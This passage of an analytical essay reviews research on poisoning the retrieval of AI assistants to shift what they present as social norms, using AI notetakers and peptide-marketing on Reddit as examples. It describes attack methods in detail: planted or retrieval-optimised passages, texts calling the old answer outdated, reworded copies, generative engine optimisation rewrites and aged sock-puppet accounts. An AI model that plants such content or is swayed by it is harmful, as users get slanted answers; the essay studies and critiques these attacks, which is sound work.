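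A single axis from support to opposition may also be too simple for norms. Passages about notetakers can differ on how many people record silently, whether colleagues mind, and whether the practice is right. Wu and Saxena argue that most debates have one main line of disagreement, and that changing the framing or the choice of evidence is unlikely to alter beliefs unless the stance changes too. That is plausible for a question such as whether to tighten carbon rules. But a page of accurate usage figures could change a user's idea of what is acceptable while hardly arguing for or against the practice.

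### What happened when planted passages filled the results

Wu and Saxena tested 452 controversial questions using 4,662 Wikipedia pages, about ten per question. For each question, they planted one, five or ten passages that a model had written to favour one side. Yang and colleagues' formula gives poisoning shares of roughly 9%, 33% and 50% for these amounts, and the highest is far above the shares in their own experiment.

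The system again passed five documents to the model. The planted passages pushed out between 15% and 98% of the relevant Wikipedia pages that would otherwise have been among the five, depending on how many passages were planted. This is probably partly because the passages answered the exact question, while many of the Wikipedia pages were long articles about a whole subject.

The answers moved toward the view in the planted passages, and more planted passages moved them further. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all shifted by similar amounts, so larger models were not obviously more resistant. Wu and Saxena had instructed the models to think critically about the passages and form their own conclusions, so the effect does not depend on ordering a model to repeat its sources. But the instruction also pushed the models to take a position,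 when an assistant might otherwise have described the disagreement.

A shift in polarization score does not measure how many answers changed sides, so its size can't be compared directly with the shifts in stance score. In both experiments, the effect went in the same direction and grew with the number of planted documents.

The shifts also varied by topic and were larger for the open-ended questions than for two other datasets, which contained narrower questions and Reddit conversations. Wu and Saxena expect the attack to be more limited where there is a strong factual consensus, because few passages can depart from it and remain accurate. The same probably applies to norms, since it would be much easier to write ten truthful pages in favour of AI notetakers than in favour of pushing into a queue.

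### Would a fact-checker notice?

Wu and Saxena ran the planted passages and the genuine Wikipedia pages through WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker that compares sentences with Wikipedia. It could not judge about 70% of the sentences in either group. Of the sentences it could judge, it found support for 73% to 79% in the planted passages but only 63% in the genuine pages. A filter based on these results would have rated the planted passages as more reliable than the genuine pages.

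WikiCheck rejected more than a third of the sentences it could judge in the genuine pages, partly because it checks each sentence without its context. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the planted passages were true, and it also marked over a fifth of their checkable sentences as false. The human review by Yang and colleagues is much better evidence that accurate documents can shift answers.

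Wu and Saxena illustrate the danger with the question of whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The unmanipulated answer describes extensive trials and monitoring. The skewed answer calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that reports of fatigue have raised concerns among some experts. Such reports may exist, but the answer gives them more prominence than the evidence justifies. An answer about a social norm could go wrong in the same way by accurately mentioning that "some workplaces" no longer ask permission.

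### From one question to a whole topic

Someone deciding whether to use a notetaker may ask several questions, about manners, privacy, law and what to tell a client. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same planted material could affect the answers to many questions at once. The researchers had a language model write up to 40 questions on each of more than 80 ProCon topics. For each side of a topic, they edited five existing documents to rank higher across all of the topic's questions, partly by adding short strings of words chosen for the search system.

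The researchers scored answers as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting, then measured the average change. Answers changed by about 0.49 with edited documents, but they also changed by about 0.24 with unedited documents because the models' answers varied between runs. The net effect of editing was therefore about 0.25, equivalent to one answer in four moving one step or one in eight switching sides. This is somewhat smaller than the largest shifts that Yang and colleagues found, and it was measured on two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

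The five edited documents were the ones least relevant to the questions, which made the attack harder. In a further test with Llama 3.1, editing the most relevant documents instead raised the net effect from 0.37 to 0.44. The edits worked mainly by changing the model's input. The share of the top three documents that supported the attacker's position rose from 43% before the edits to at least 70% afterwards.

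In society and culture, the category closest to norms, the net shift in Llama 3.1's answers was 0.37 when the edited documents opposed a proposition and 0.17 when they supported it. For Qwen 2.5, the shifts were 0.32 and 0.27. These differences between opposing and supporting documents are too inconsistent to show that discouraging a practice is easier than normalising it. One topic was whether binge-watching is good for you, and the answers changed from mixed to mostly approving or mostly disapproving, depending on the documents.

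Much of the same team later extended the attack to neighbouring topics in *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They built a network of related questions around each of 40 subjects, averaging 146 questions per network. To influence opinion about whether AI stocks are a bubble, for instance, an attacker might plant documents relevant to questions about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. For notetakers, an attacker might plant pages about productivity, remote work and accessibility that treat silent recording as ordinary.

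The researchers planted ten documents per network among passages from real web searches. The results depended heavily on the retrieval system, as the following figures for Llama 3.1 show.

| Retrieval system | Side planted | Questions with a planted document in the top five | Answers that moved towards the planted side |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | Supporting | 44% | 27% |
| BGE | Opposing | 39% | 33% |
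| Qwen-Embedding | Supporting | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen-Embedding | Opposing | 13% | 14% |

Some of the movement in the last column is probably noise. The researchers also tested PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG with Qwen-Embedding. These attacks placed a planted document in the top five for only about 1% of questions, yet 4% to 6% of answers moved towards the planted side, so the planted documents could not have caused most of those changes. If the same background rate applies to DiscourseFlip, it caused perhaps 6% to 10% of answers to move with this retrieval system. That is still a large effect for ten documents spread over 146 questions, but much smaller than the results with BGE suggest.

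### Attacks that fail on ordinary documents

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that researchers have often tested attacks under unrealistically favourable conditions. Practical retrieval systems cut long documents into short chunks before storing them. This can split a planted passage so that neither part ranks well or has the intended effect. Users also phrase their questions in ways the attacker did not expect. In tests with factual questions, rewording reduced the success of earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%.

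Hu and colleagues developed a method called Confundo, which trains a small model to write passages of about 30 words that would survive both problems. On factual questions, rewording reduced its success by only 7%. They then used it to try to make answers to ProCon questions negative. Without planted passages, 6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were negative. Confundo raised this to 60%, whereas Topic-FlipRAG and a related attack reached at most 10%.

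The jump to 60% is the most dramatic result in this group of studies, but it concerns tone, because a sentiment classifier judged whether each answer sounded negative, not whether it opposed the proposition. An answer in favour of banning smoking in restaurants could easily sound negative, since it would discuss disease and death. The weak result for Topic-FlipRAG has the same limitation, because the method was designed to change stance and Hu and colleagues measured tone.

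Chunking probably hinders ordinary persuasion less than it hinders these specialised passages. If every part of an article favours recording meetings, each chunk will be one-sided too. A company that wants assistants to repeat its view of meeting etiquette can publish a long, consistent guide and has little need for a trained passage-writer.

### What would differ in a commercial assistant

These studies all used retrieval systems that the researchers had built themselves, and none tested whether planted web pages changed a commercial assistant's conclusions. Several features of the experiments probably make the effect look larger than it would be in practice.

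The instructions are the clearest example. Yang and colleagues told their models to use only the retrieved documents, to answer directly in three to five sentences, and not to refuse or complain that the evidence was insufficient. This ruled out the two most obvious ways to resist one-sided documents. A commercial assistant that retrieves five articles in favour of silent recording could add, from its training, that many people dislike being recorded, or warn the user that all five come from vendors. Gong and colleagues went further in the DiscourseFlip tests by using versions of Llama and Qwen modified to stop them refusing requests.

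The models in the experiment by Yang and colleagues also received only the body of each document, without a title, so they usually could not tell a company's marketing from a newspaper report. Commercial assistants can generally identify the website a page comes from. An assistant might therefore discount a notetaker company's claims about etiquette, or it might give them extra weight because the company looks like an expert on meetings.

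Even a determined campaign would struggle to reach a poisoning share near 19% on a long-established norm such as tipping, which many documents already cover. By the formula, an attacker needs about 0.23 planted documents for every existing one, or about seven for 30 existing documents, 70 for 300, and 700 for 3,000.

However, an attacker can succeed with very few documents if the system ranks them highly enough, because the model receives only the top-ranked results. In the DiscourseFlip tests, each subject had about 17,000 passages of web text, so the ten planted documents were less than 0.1% of the total. They still reached the top five for 13% to 44% of the questions, because the researchers had optimised them for retrieval.

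Planted documents are harder to rank highly on the real web than in the laboratory. The laboratory systems ranked documents by how closely their meaning matched the question, and the researchers inserted the planted documents directly into the collection. A web search engine can also consider a site's reputation and filter out spam. In the Fudan field test, assistants cited the planted opinion articles in only about one response in 20. An attack that would tilt a third of the answers in a laboratory may therefore have little effect on the web if the assistant rarely finds the documents.

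Reading more pages may also help. When Gong and colleagues varied the number of retrieved documents in the DiscourseFlip tests, the average shift in stance was largest with seven documents and smaller with nine, even though planted documents appeared more often with nine. The additional genuine documents seem to have diluted them. Assistants that consult dozens of pages might be swayed less for the same reason, if the other pages don't have the same slant.

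The effect could be weaker or stronger for questions about norms than for the test questions. Most of the ProCon questions ask whether a policy or practice is good, and the planted documents supply arguments. A question about what people accept calls for evidence about people, so a single good survey could outweigh several opinion pieces. But developers train models to be even-handed about well-known controversies, and a model may not treat etiquette for notetakers as one. It might then adopt the sources' view more readily than it would on gun control.

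The laboratory conditions are most realistic for new practices. If only ten relevant pages exist on whether a therapist may use a notetaker without asking the patient, two or three more from vendors would bring the poisoning share to 17% or 23%. Two competing companies could reach that level without planning an attack if each published an ordinary guide for therapists.

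## Why is a claim that a norm has changed easy to plant and hard to check?

Assistants search the web because their training goes out of date, so searching is useful only if they let new documents override what they learned. This gives an advantage to anyone who claims that the old view no longer holds. A notetaker company can agree that people used to ask before recording and claim that they have stopped, without having to defend silent recording or dispute the older pages that recommend asking. A true report of such a change is exactly the kind of news the assistant was searching for, and a false one may look just the same.

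### Newer pages have an advantage

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rank text higher when it looks recent. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, sort 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 search queries. They then added invented publication dates, without changing the text, and had the models sort the passages again. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier, so the top passage appeared to come from 1926.

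Every model moved newer-looking passages up. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. The average effect was modest, because neighbouring passages were one year apart, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the new top ten came from about five places further down. Some of the shift may be noise, since the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made it newer.

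A second test largely avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, then dated the one a model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025. On average, this reversed up to 25% of a model's preferences.

The preference for newer pages also appears in more recent models. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, two versions of a product review and recorded which one the answer cited first. When only the date differed, all six tended to cite the 2026 version before the 2019 version, with estimated odds of at least 14 to 1. The 2026 version's advantage over an undated one was much less consistent. The researchers work for a marketing software company and tested only product reviews, where an old page may well list the wrong price.

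Most of the models also favoured confident wording over hedged wording. An honest description of a norm usually needs hedges, because practice differs between offices and people. These models may therefore favour a company's flat statement that everyone now records over a careful survey report.

Live assistants cite fairly recent pages. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the median age of cited pages ranged from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* found that 61% of the dated pages cited for time-sensitive queries were less than 30 days old, compared with 32% for all queries. These figures alone don't show a bias toward newer pages, since a newer page is often the better source.

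For norms, however, a preference for new pages favours claims of change, because people have little reason to write about a norm that stays the same. A 2019 etiquette column that recommends asking before recording may still describe what colleagues expect, but no newspaper will confirm this every year. Notetaker companies and writers of workplace trend lists do publish every year. They can also make an old page look new with a minor edit that resets its displayed date. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are edits of this kind.

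### Calling the old answer outdated

A planted text can also give the model a reason to disregard older documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one text per question, presenting the correct answer as outdated and a false one as current. In tests on 300 factual questions, four GPT models read five retrieved documents per question and gave the false answer in 84% to 98% of cases. PoisonedRAG, which mainly asserts the false answer, succeeded in 48% to 83% of cases when also limited to one text.

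The difference was larger when the researchers added more documents with the correct answer. On one set of questions, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell from about 96% to 80%. The extra documents probably helped less against CorruptRAG because its planted text had already given the model a reason to discount them. A detector designed to find malicious instructions flagged 10% of the planted texts and 20% of the clean ones.

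Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, went further by planting a short story of how knowledge had changed. The story acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and reports that several authorities now agree on the new one. Planting one such document per question succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases across three question sets and four small models. In the same tests, the two versions of CorruptRAG reached only 28% to 77%, so success rates depend heavily on the set-up. The document collections were also unrealistically small. For one question set, the 100 planted documents were mixed with at most 127 genuine ones.

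The questions in both studies had fixed answers, such as who played a certain role in a film. To make a false update to such an answer plausible, an attacker must invent an event, such as the discovery of lost records, and a sceptical reader could look for other reports of it. Social norms usually change without such an event, so an attacker has less to invent and a reader has less to check.

### What makes a model accept a wrong norm?

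The most direct evidence on norms comes from *The Culture Within*, by Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to turn norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes customs in different countries, into 9,261 short scenarios set in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where, according to the Atlas, people do not open gifts immediately.

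The researchers asked three openly available models what the person in each scenario should do. They varied whether the prompt included the country, a relevant value such as humility, the true norm, or a norm that contradicted it. Two other models judged whether each answer matched the documented norm, without being told which information the first model had received. Their judgements agreed with human annotators' about 86% of the time.

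When the prompt named only the country, 58% to 75% of answers matched the documented norm. When it also included a contradictory norm, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. The models still retained the information about the country. Blocking the contradictory norm inside the model restored the correct answer in 86% to 89% of the scenarios that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly from the country alone.

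The researchers then changed only how the prompt presented the contradictory norm, using 400 scenarios (200 for Qwen). The table gives the share of answers that still matched the documented norm.

| How the prompt presented the contradictory norm | Qwen 3.5 (27B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 5.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| With no source | 48.0% | 15.2% | 18.0% |
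| As something the user had heard | 86.0% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| With no source, but ahead of the country's name | 80.5% | 43.5% | 38.8% |
| With a remark that the user doubted it | 91.0% | 59.5% | 43.2% |

Qwen seemed much more resistant than the other two when the norm had no source, but it was the least resistant when the norm had one. This matters for retrieval because web pages usually have an apparent source. A notetaker company's guide to meeting etiquette is more like the guide in the first row than like hearsay. A user could protect the answer by expressing doubt, but has little reason to if they're asking because they don't know the norm.

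The researchers put the contradictory norm directly into the prompt, whereas an assistant searching the web would read it on a page, usually alongside other pages. The three models are also much smaller than the best commercial ones. The false norms were about what is customary in a country, and none included a claim that the custom had recently changed. Such a claim might work even better, because it would explain why the norm differs from what the model learned in training.

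### People's statements are the evidence

An assistant can check a false claim about when a bridge opened against independent records. But much of the evidence for a norm is what people say they accept and expect, so a planted page that describes office workers as comfortable with silent recording imitates that evidence.

An assistant often cannot determine whether a norm has changed by reasoning from general principles either. Wynn and colleagues point out that many norms, including dress codes and greeting rituals, are arbitrary rules that hold because a community enforces them. To test whether models can learn such rules, they made up 48 and had models infer them only from community members' interactions. Someone who can imitate several members could presumably teach a model a rule the community does not have.

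A survey of office workers, or data on how often people object to being recorded, would be much harder to fake than an opinion piece. But there may be no such evidence about a new practice. The claim could also become true if enough people read it and stop objecting, so a survey taken a year later might not show that it was false when the company published it.

### How much should five pages count?

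Suppose an assistant finds five pages reporting that people no longer expect anyone to ask before using a notetaker. How strongly these pages suggest that the norm has changed depends on why all five exist, as a Bayes' rule calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Before reading the pages, the assistant gives a 20% probability that the norm has changed. The likelihood ratio of a page measures how much more probable the page would be if the norm had changed than if it had not. A ratio of 3 might suit an etiquette columnist who has no stake in the answer and usually, but not always, judges such changes correctly. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio for each independent page:

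odds after reading = odds before reading × ratio for page 1 × ratio for page 2 × …

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If five independent pages each triple the odds, the odds rise by a factor of 243, to 0.25 × 243 = 60.75. Converting back to a probability gives 60.75 ÷ 61.75, or 98%.

| Origin of the five pages | Combined ratio | Probability that the norm has changed |
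|---|---|---|
| Five writers who investigated separately | 243 | 98% |
| One writer, whose article four other sites copied | 3 | 43% |
| Five companies that would publish the claim in any case | 1 | 20% |

The case in the third row is the hardest to detect. Five notetaker companies can each write their own guide without copying or coordinating, and every similarity test will classify the guides as separate. But the guides are no evidence of whether the norm has changed, because the companies would have published them either way. An assistant that counts them as independent evidence will be 98% confident that the norm has changed, when it should have stayed at 20%.

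A page deserves more weight when it goes against its publisher's interest. If a company that sells a notetaking tool advises hosts to announce it, that is fairly good evidence that people still expect to be told, although the company may also be worried about the law.

Many real cases fall between independence and copying. Five columnists might interview different people but all start from the same industry report. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this, in which *k* reports whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth

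*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the five columns are worth 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent reports. Used as an exponent in the notetaker example, this gives a probability of about 61%. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so this is only a rough guide.

The number of independent sources can differ between claims in the same pages. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a system retrieves from the number of independent origins behind them, and notes that two articles can share an origin for one claim but not for another. For example, two articles on notetakers might take their usage figures from the same report but do their own interviews about whether colleagues mind. They would then count as one source on what people do and two on what people approve of.

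### Do models treat copies as confirmation?

Some models are more likely to accept a false claim when several outlets carry the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on news reports about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Microsoft's phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%.

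Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. Adding a note that these were rewrites of one story reduced its acceptance to 36%. When a similar note was added to identical reports, it accepted none of the claims, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, since it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report with no note.

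Rewording also has an advantage on contested questions. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. But when an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases (about 1.4 on average, compared with 2.0).

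Repetition can also outweigh a source's standing. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 openly available models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users. But when a claim from one social media account appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to a conflicting government claim that appeared once. These were factual claims about invented people, places and products.

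The evidence on exact repetition is mixed, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount it strongly. Reworded copies are probably the greater problem because they are also harder to find. Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share may be higher because their sample covered only part of the collection. Their text-matching method caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the rewrites that three language models made of 200 articles.

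Telling a model to count each source only once can overcorrect for repetition. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and calculated the correct probability exactly. When reports from the same source were copies, the instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers. When the reports had separate errors, each added some evidence, which the instruction told the models to ignore. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability.

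### What refusing to update would cost

An assistant that kept its old answer unless the evidence for a change was overwhelming could resist planted claims, but it would also preserve norms that were common in its training data even after they had changed. This policy would favour the people who wrote most of that text, and everyone else would have to argue against a record they had little part in making. For example, an assistant that had followed it would still call remote work unprofessional.

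Naphade tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to change their answers less in response to retrieved documents, although the trend was loose. If the trend holds, larger models would be harder to manipulate but also slower to reflect a real change in norms.

The two effects are hard to separate because true and false updates look similar to a model. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims and legitimate updates, all of which contradicted the models' existing knowledge. Without any reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of each. After three differently worded reports, it accepted 31% of the false claims and 41% of the true updates.

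Requiring two separate sources did not solve the problem either. In a simulated stream of news, this rule rejected half of the true claims because only one source had reported them. It admitted 57% of the false claims that spread through copying, because the copy detector missed some copies and counted them as new sources. It also admitted every false claim that two outlets had coordinated to report.

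Arif and colleagues had more success by training their models on examples that corrected a contradictory norm. After this training, 85% to 93% of answers matched the documented norm even when the prompt contradicted it. But the training also made answers match 5 to 7 percentage points less often when the prompt stated a true norm.

That harm is probably greater when a norm has really changed. In the experiment, the true norms came from the same reference as the correct answers, so they agreed with whatever the model had correctly learned about the country. A norm that changed after training would contradict what the model had learned, as the false norms did, and the training rewarded the model for rejecting those. The researchers warn that a resistant model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

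The notetaker calculation shows why no threshold avoids both errors. Suppose the assistant reports a change only when its probability reaches 90%. Three independent reports would bring it to 87% and four to 95%, so the assistant needs four. Early in a real change there may be only two, which give 69%, and the assistant would keep repeating the old norm. With a 65% threshold, it would report the change after two reports, but a planted article and a reworded copy would then be enough to mislead it if it mistook them for independent reports.

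Relying on established publishers has a similar drawback. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions often reproduce the inequalities of their society, and that marginalised people can be more credible than the institutional view that drowns them out. Deaf employees may know better than any business journalist whether colleagues accept their use of a notetaker to follow meetings, but their account might exist only in a few forum posts.

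Many real changes also begin with a few organised campaigners. A bereaved mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, when many Americans tolerated drunk driving. If AI assistants had existed in the group's first year, they would have found a few similar pages, written by people who wanted the norm to change and would have published them whether or not it was changing. By the calculation above, those pages would have been no evidence that most people already disapproved of drunk driving, though they would have contained good arguments for disapproving of it.

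A notetaker company's pages can have the same pattern, and whether its campaign is legitimate doesn't determine whether its claim is true. For both campaigns, an accurate answer would report who wants the norm to change and why, without presenting the change as having already happened. To do this, the assistant has to know who is behind the pages, which it may not be able to tell from their text.

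## How do companies and campaigners shape what assistants present as normal?

A notetaker company that publishes a guide to meeting etiquette mainly wants assistants to recommend its product, and any effect on the norm is incidental. Most generative engine optimization, also called answer engine optimization (AEO), has the same aim. Practitioners sell clients a place in assistants' answers, and researchers have mostly tested whether a page or brand gets that place. But an answer that recommends notetakers to therapists also implies that therapists use them, so promotion can make a practice look normal even when nobody argues that it is.

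### Nine ways to rewrite a page

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the practice, reported the trade's best-known figure, a gain in visibility of up to 40%. The researchers had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, for instance by making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative. Others added statistics, quotations, references or keywords from the user's question.

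The researchers collected 10,000 questions, each with the text of the top five Google results, and ran their main tests on 1,000 of them. For each question, they gave the five pages to GPT-3.5, rewrote one page, and measured how much of the answer's text GPT-3.5 credited to that page, giving more weight to sentences near the start. An equal split would give each page 20%, and the pages chosen for rewriting averaged 19.3% beforehand. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered the average to 17.7%.

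The model was already reading these pages, so the gain doesn't measure whether a search would find them. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) complains that marketers often present the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

The added material also did not have to be true. In one example, about whether robots should replace human workers, the rewriting model added a claim to an article that robots' involvement had risen 70% over a decade, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. A made-up percentage of offices that record silently might work just as well.

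### What happened when others repeated the test

Two years later, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *C-SEO Bench* that most such rewrites had little effect. They tested seven of the original methods and two new ones on about 1,900 questions, and measured whether the model cited the rewritten page earlier in its answer. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject showed a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, all for product descriptions, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

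Debate was the closest of the six subjects to social norms. It had 142 controversial questions, with short texts from both sides. The table compares the results for GPT-4o-mini with those of the original test, which covered all kinds of questions.

| Change to the page | Share of the answer in the 2023 test (19.3% before) | Places gained in the order of citations, debate questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
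| Quotations added | 27.2% | −0.19 |
| Statistics added | 25.2% | −0.80 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% | +0.32 |
| References added | 24.6% | −0.15 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +0.01 |
| Page moved to the top of the model's input | not tested | +1.54 |

None of the gains from rewriting was significant on debate questions. Adding statistics seems to have hurt, although Aggarwal and colleagues had found debate to be one of the categories where it helped most. Moving an unchanged page to the top of the input helped far more than any rewrite.

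Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the use of different measures, since a model can write at length about a page without making it the first citation. That probably does not fully explain it, because the 2023 test also found gains on a score based on position alone. The tests also used different models and questions.

In November 2026, Kong, Wang and colleagues tested rewrites on current commercial assistants in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a public website. The versions had the same specifications and nearly the same price, but one used text generated from a template and the other five used rewrites by different methods. The researchers then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

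A method called CORE adds text to a page and keeps revising it according to how a model ranks the result. In this test, its last revisions used ChatGPT's own rankings. CORE ranked first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% expected by chance. Adding statistics, a simpler method, ranked first for only 5% to 11%. All five rewrites still had a better average rank than the template text on all three assistants.

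The products were otherwise identical, so a slight preference for one wording could decide the order. Real pages differ in much more than wording, and a template is easy to improve on. The result also depended on the model. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same texts directly, it ranked CORE's version last on average and most often put the template text first. Gemini picked CORE for 82.5% of brands in one run at equal prices, but for 24% and 29% in two others. CORE's page was listed last in one of those two runs and first in the other, so its position cannot explain the drop.

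Rewriting a product page does little to overcome a brand's obscurity. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models rank sets of five product pages. Rewriting a page without changing its facts hardly affected its rank, but replacing the real brand with an invented one while keeping the details lowered it significantly.

These tests all measure visibility as a contest between pages, so competitors' gains cancel out. Puerto and colleagues found that the two best methods helped less as more of the competing pages adopted them. This is less reassuring for norms, because rival notetaker companies all benefit if an assistant treats recording as routine, even though they compete over whose product it names. If every company optimises its pages, none may gain on the others, but together they could still displace columnists or surveys from the answer.

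### Being found, and being mentioned by others

A page has to pass several steps before an assistant cites it, and Martinez multiplies their probabilities:

chance of a citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that the search finds the page × chance that the answer cites a page it has found

In one study of Swiss queries that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT searched in about 42% of cases. Suppose a search finds a company's page 10% of the time, and the answer cites the page in 30% of those cases. The chance of a citation is then 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 1.3%. If the company rewrote the page and answers cited it in 40% of the cases where a search found it, but searches found it only 7% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. A test like the one in 2023 would still count the rewrite as a success.

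SAGEO Arena, a test that Martinez singles out because it included the search step, had a similar result. In its collection of about 171,000 pages, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to appear among the first 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited in the end. Martinez concludes that none of the 45 studies shows a stable effect across platforms and over time on whether assistants find a page.

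This makes sellers' success stories hard to judge. In another study in the survey, visits from ChatGPT to a website rose 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some of the pages. But visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. The estimated effect of the optimisation was a 1.8-fold increase, and a check using a placebo date left it unclear whether that effect was real.

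Practitioners therefore also try to get a client mentioned on pages that assistants already use. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that assistants strongly favour earned media, meaning coverage that other people write, and advises brands to put it ahead of their own content. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which analysed more than 100,000 answers about brands, found instead that about 78% of citations went to corporate websites. The difference may partly reflect how the two papers classify pages, since a list on one company's website can be coverage of another company.

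Ranked "best of" lists were the most-cited format in that second study, with about 21% of all citations. Companies often write these lists themselves. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best of something and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own list that ranked the company first.

A list of this kind can affect a norm without stating one. "The ten best AI notetakers for therapists" implies that therapists use notetakers and leaves open only which product to choose. An assistant that draws on the list may pass on this assumption without any explicit claim about acceptability that someone could check. None of these studies measured whether assistants do this.

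*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* found that whether an answer favoured a brand changed about 6.7 times as often as whether it mentioned the brand. If assistants' accounts of norms vary as much, one screenshot of an assistant calling silent recording normal is weak evidence that a campaign worked.

### Peptide sellers in a biohacking forum

The documented case closest to a norm concerns peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of building muscle, healing injuries or slowing ageing. Some peptides, such as insulin, are established medicines, but PolitiFact notes that many of those popular among athletes and wellness enthusiasts have neither been approved by the US drug regulator nor undergone the safety trials that approval requires. Scientific American's *Peptides promise longevity and healing. Does the science back them up?* also finds little clinical evidence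 for the benefits of injecting grey-market products.

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were using the forum to influence AI answers. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported the decision on 3 June.

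PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) gives a fuller account of what the moderators saw. Some brands, or people they paid, recommended products in the comments. One moderator regarded some of this as ordinary word of mouth but was alarmed by a method attributed to marketing agencies. Someone posts a broad question that everybody has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. The thread fills with genuine replies, which makes assistants more likely to use it, and the agency's accounts then mention a brand where it looks spontaneous. These accounts have often posted about unrelated subjects for some time so that they pass as normal users.

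These posts suggest a norm more strongly than a product page does because they appear to come from people who use a peptide, not from a seller claiming that people do. A dozen comments comparing brands suggest that many members inject the substance and that the others don't object, even if no one says so. As with the lists, the discussion is about which product to use rather than whether to use one.

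It is not known how much of this the companies intended or how many posts were planted. The moderators relied largely on recognising patterns and worried about punishing honest members. The vitamin D thread was one moderator's illustration of the method, not a record of a peptide campaign.

Neither PPC Land nor TechSpot reports how ChatGPT or Google's AI search answered questions about peptides before and after the posts appeared, which is the most important gap in the coverage. The case is good evidence that moderators found what they believed was an attempt to manipulate the assistants, but there is no evidence that the posts changed any answers.

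Any effect probably differs between assistants, since some cite Reddit far more than others. Even a clear change in the answers would be hard to attribute to planted content, because the moderators also described a sharp rise in real interest in peptides. An assistant that calls peptide use common among biohackers might be reporting that interest correctly.

In *$200 got me a vial of peptides in minutes* (Madden-Smith, 2026), an investigation from New Zealand, a buyer describes telling a chatbot what was in the vial and asking for a protocol for injecting it. The buyer did not ask whether people consider this sensible. A chatbot that answers only the question asked treats the practice as ordinary, even if no planted posts influenced its answer.

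### How the forum and Reddit responded

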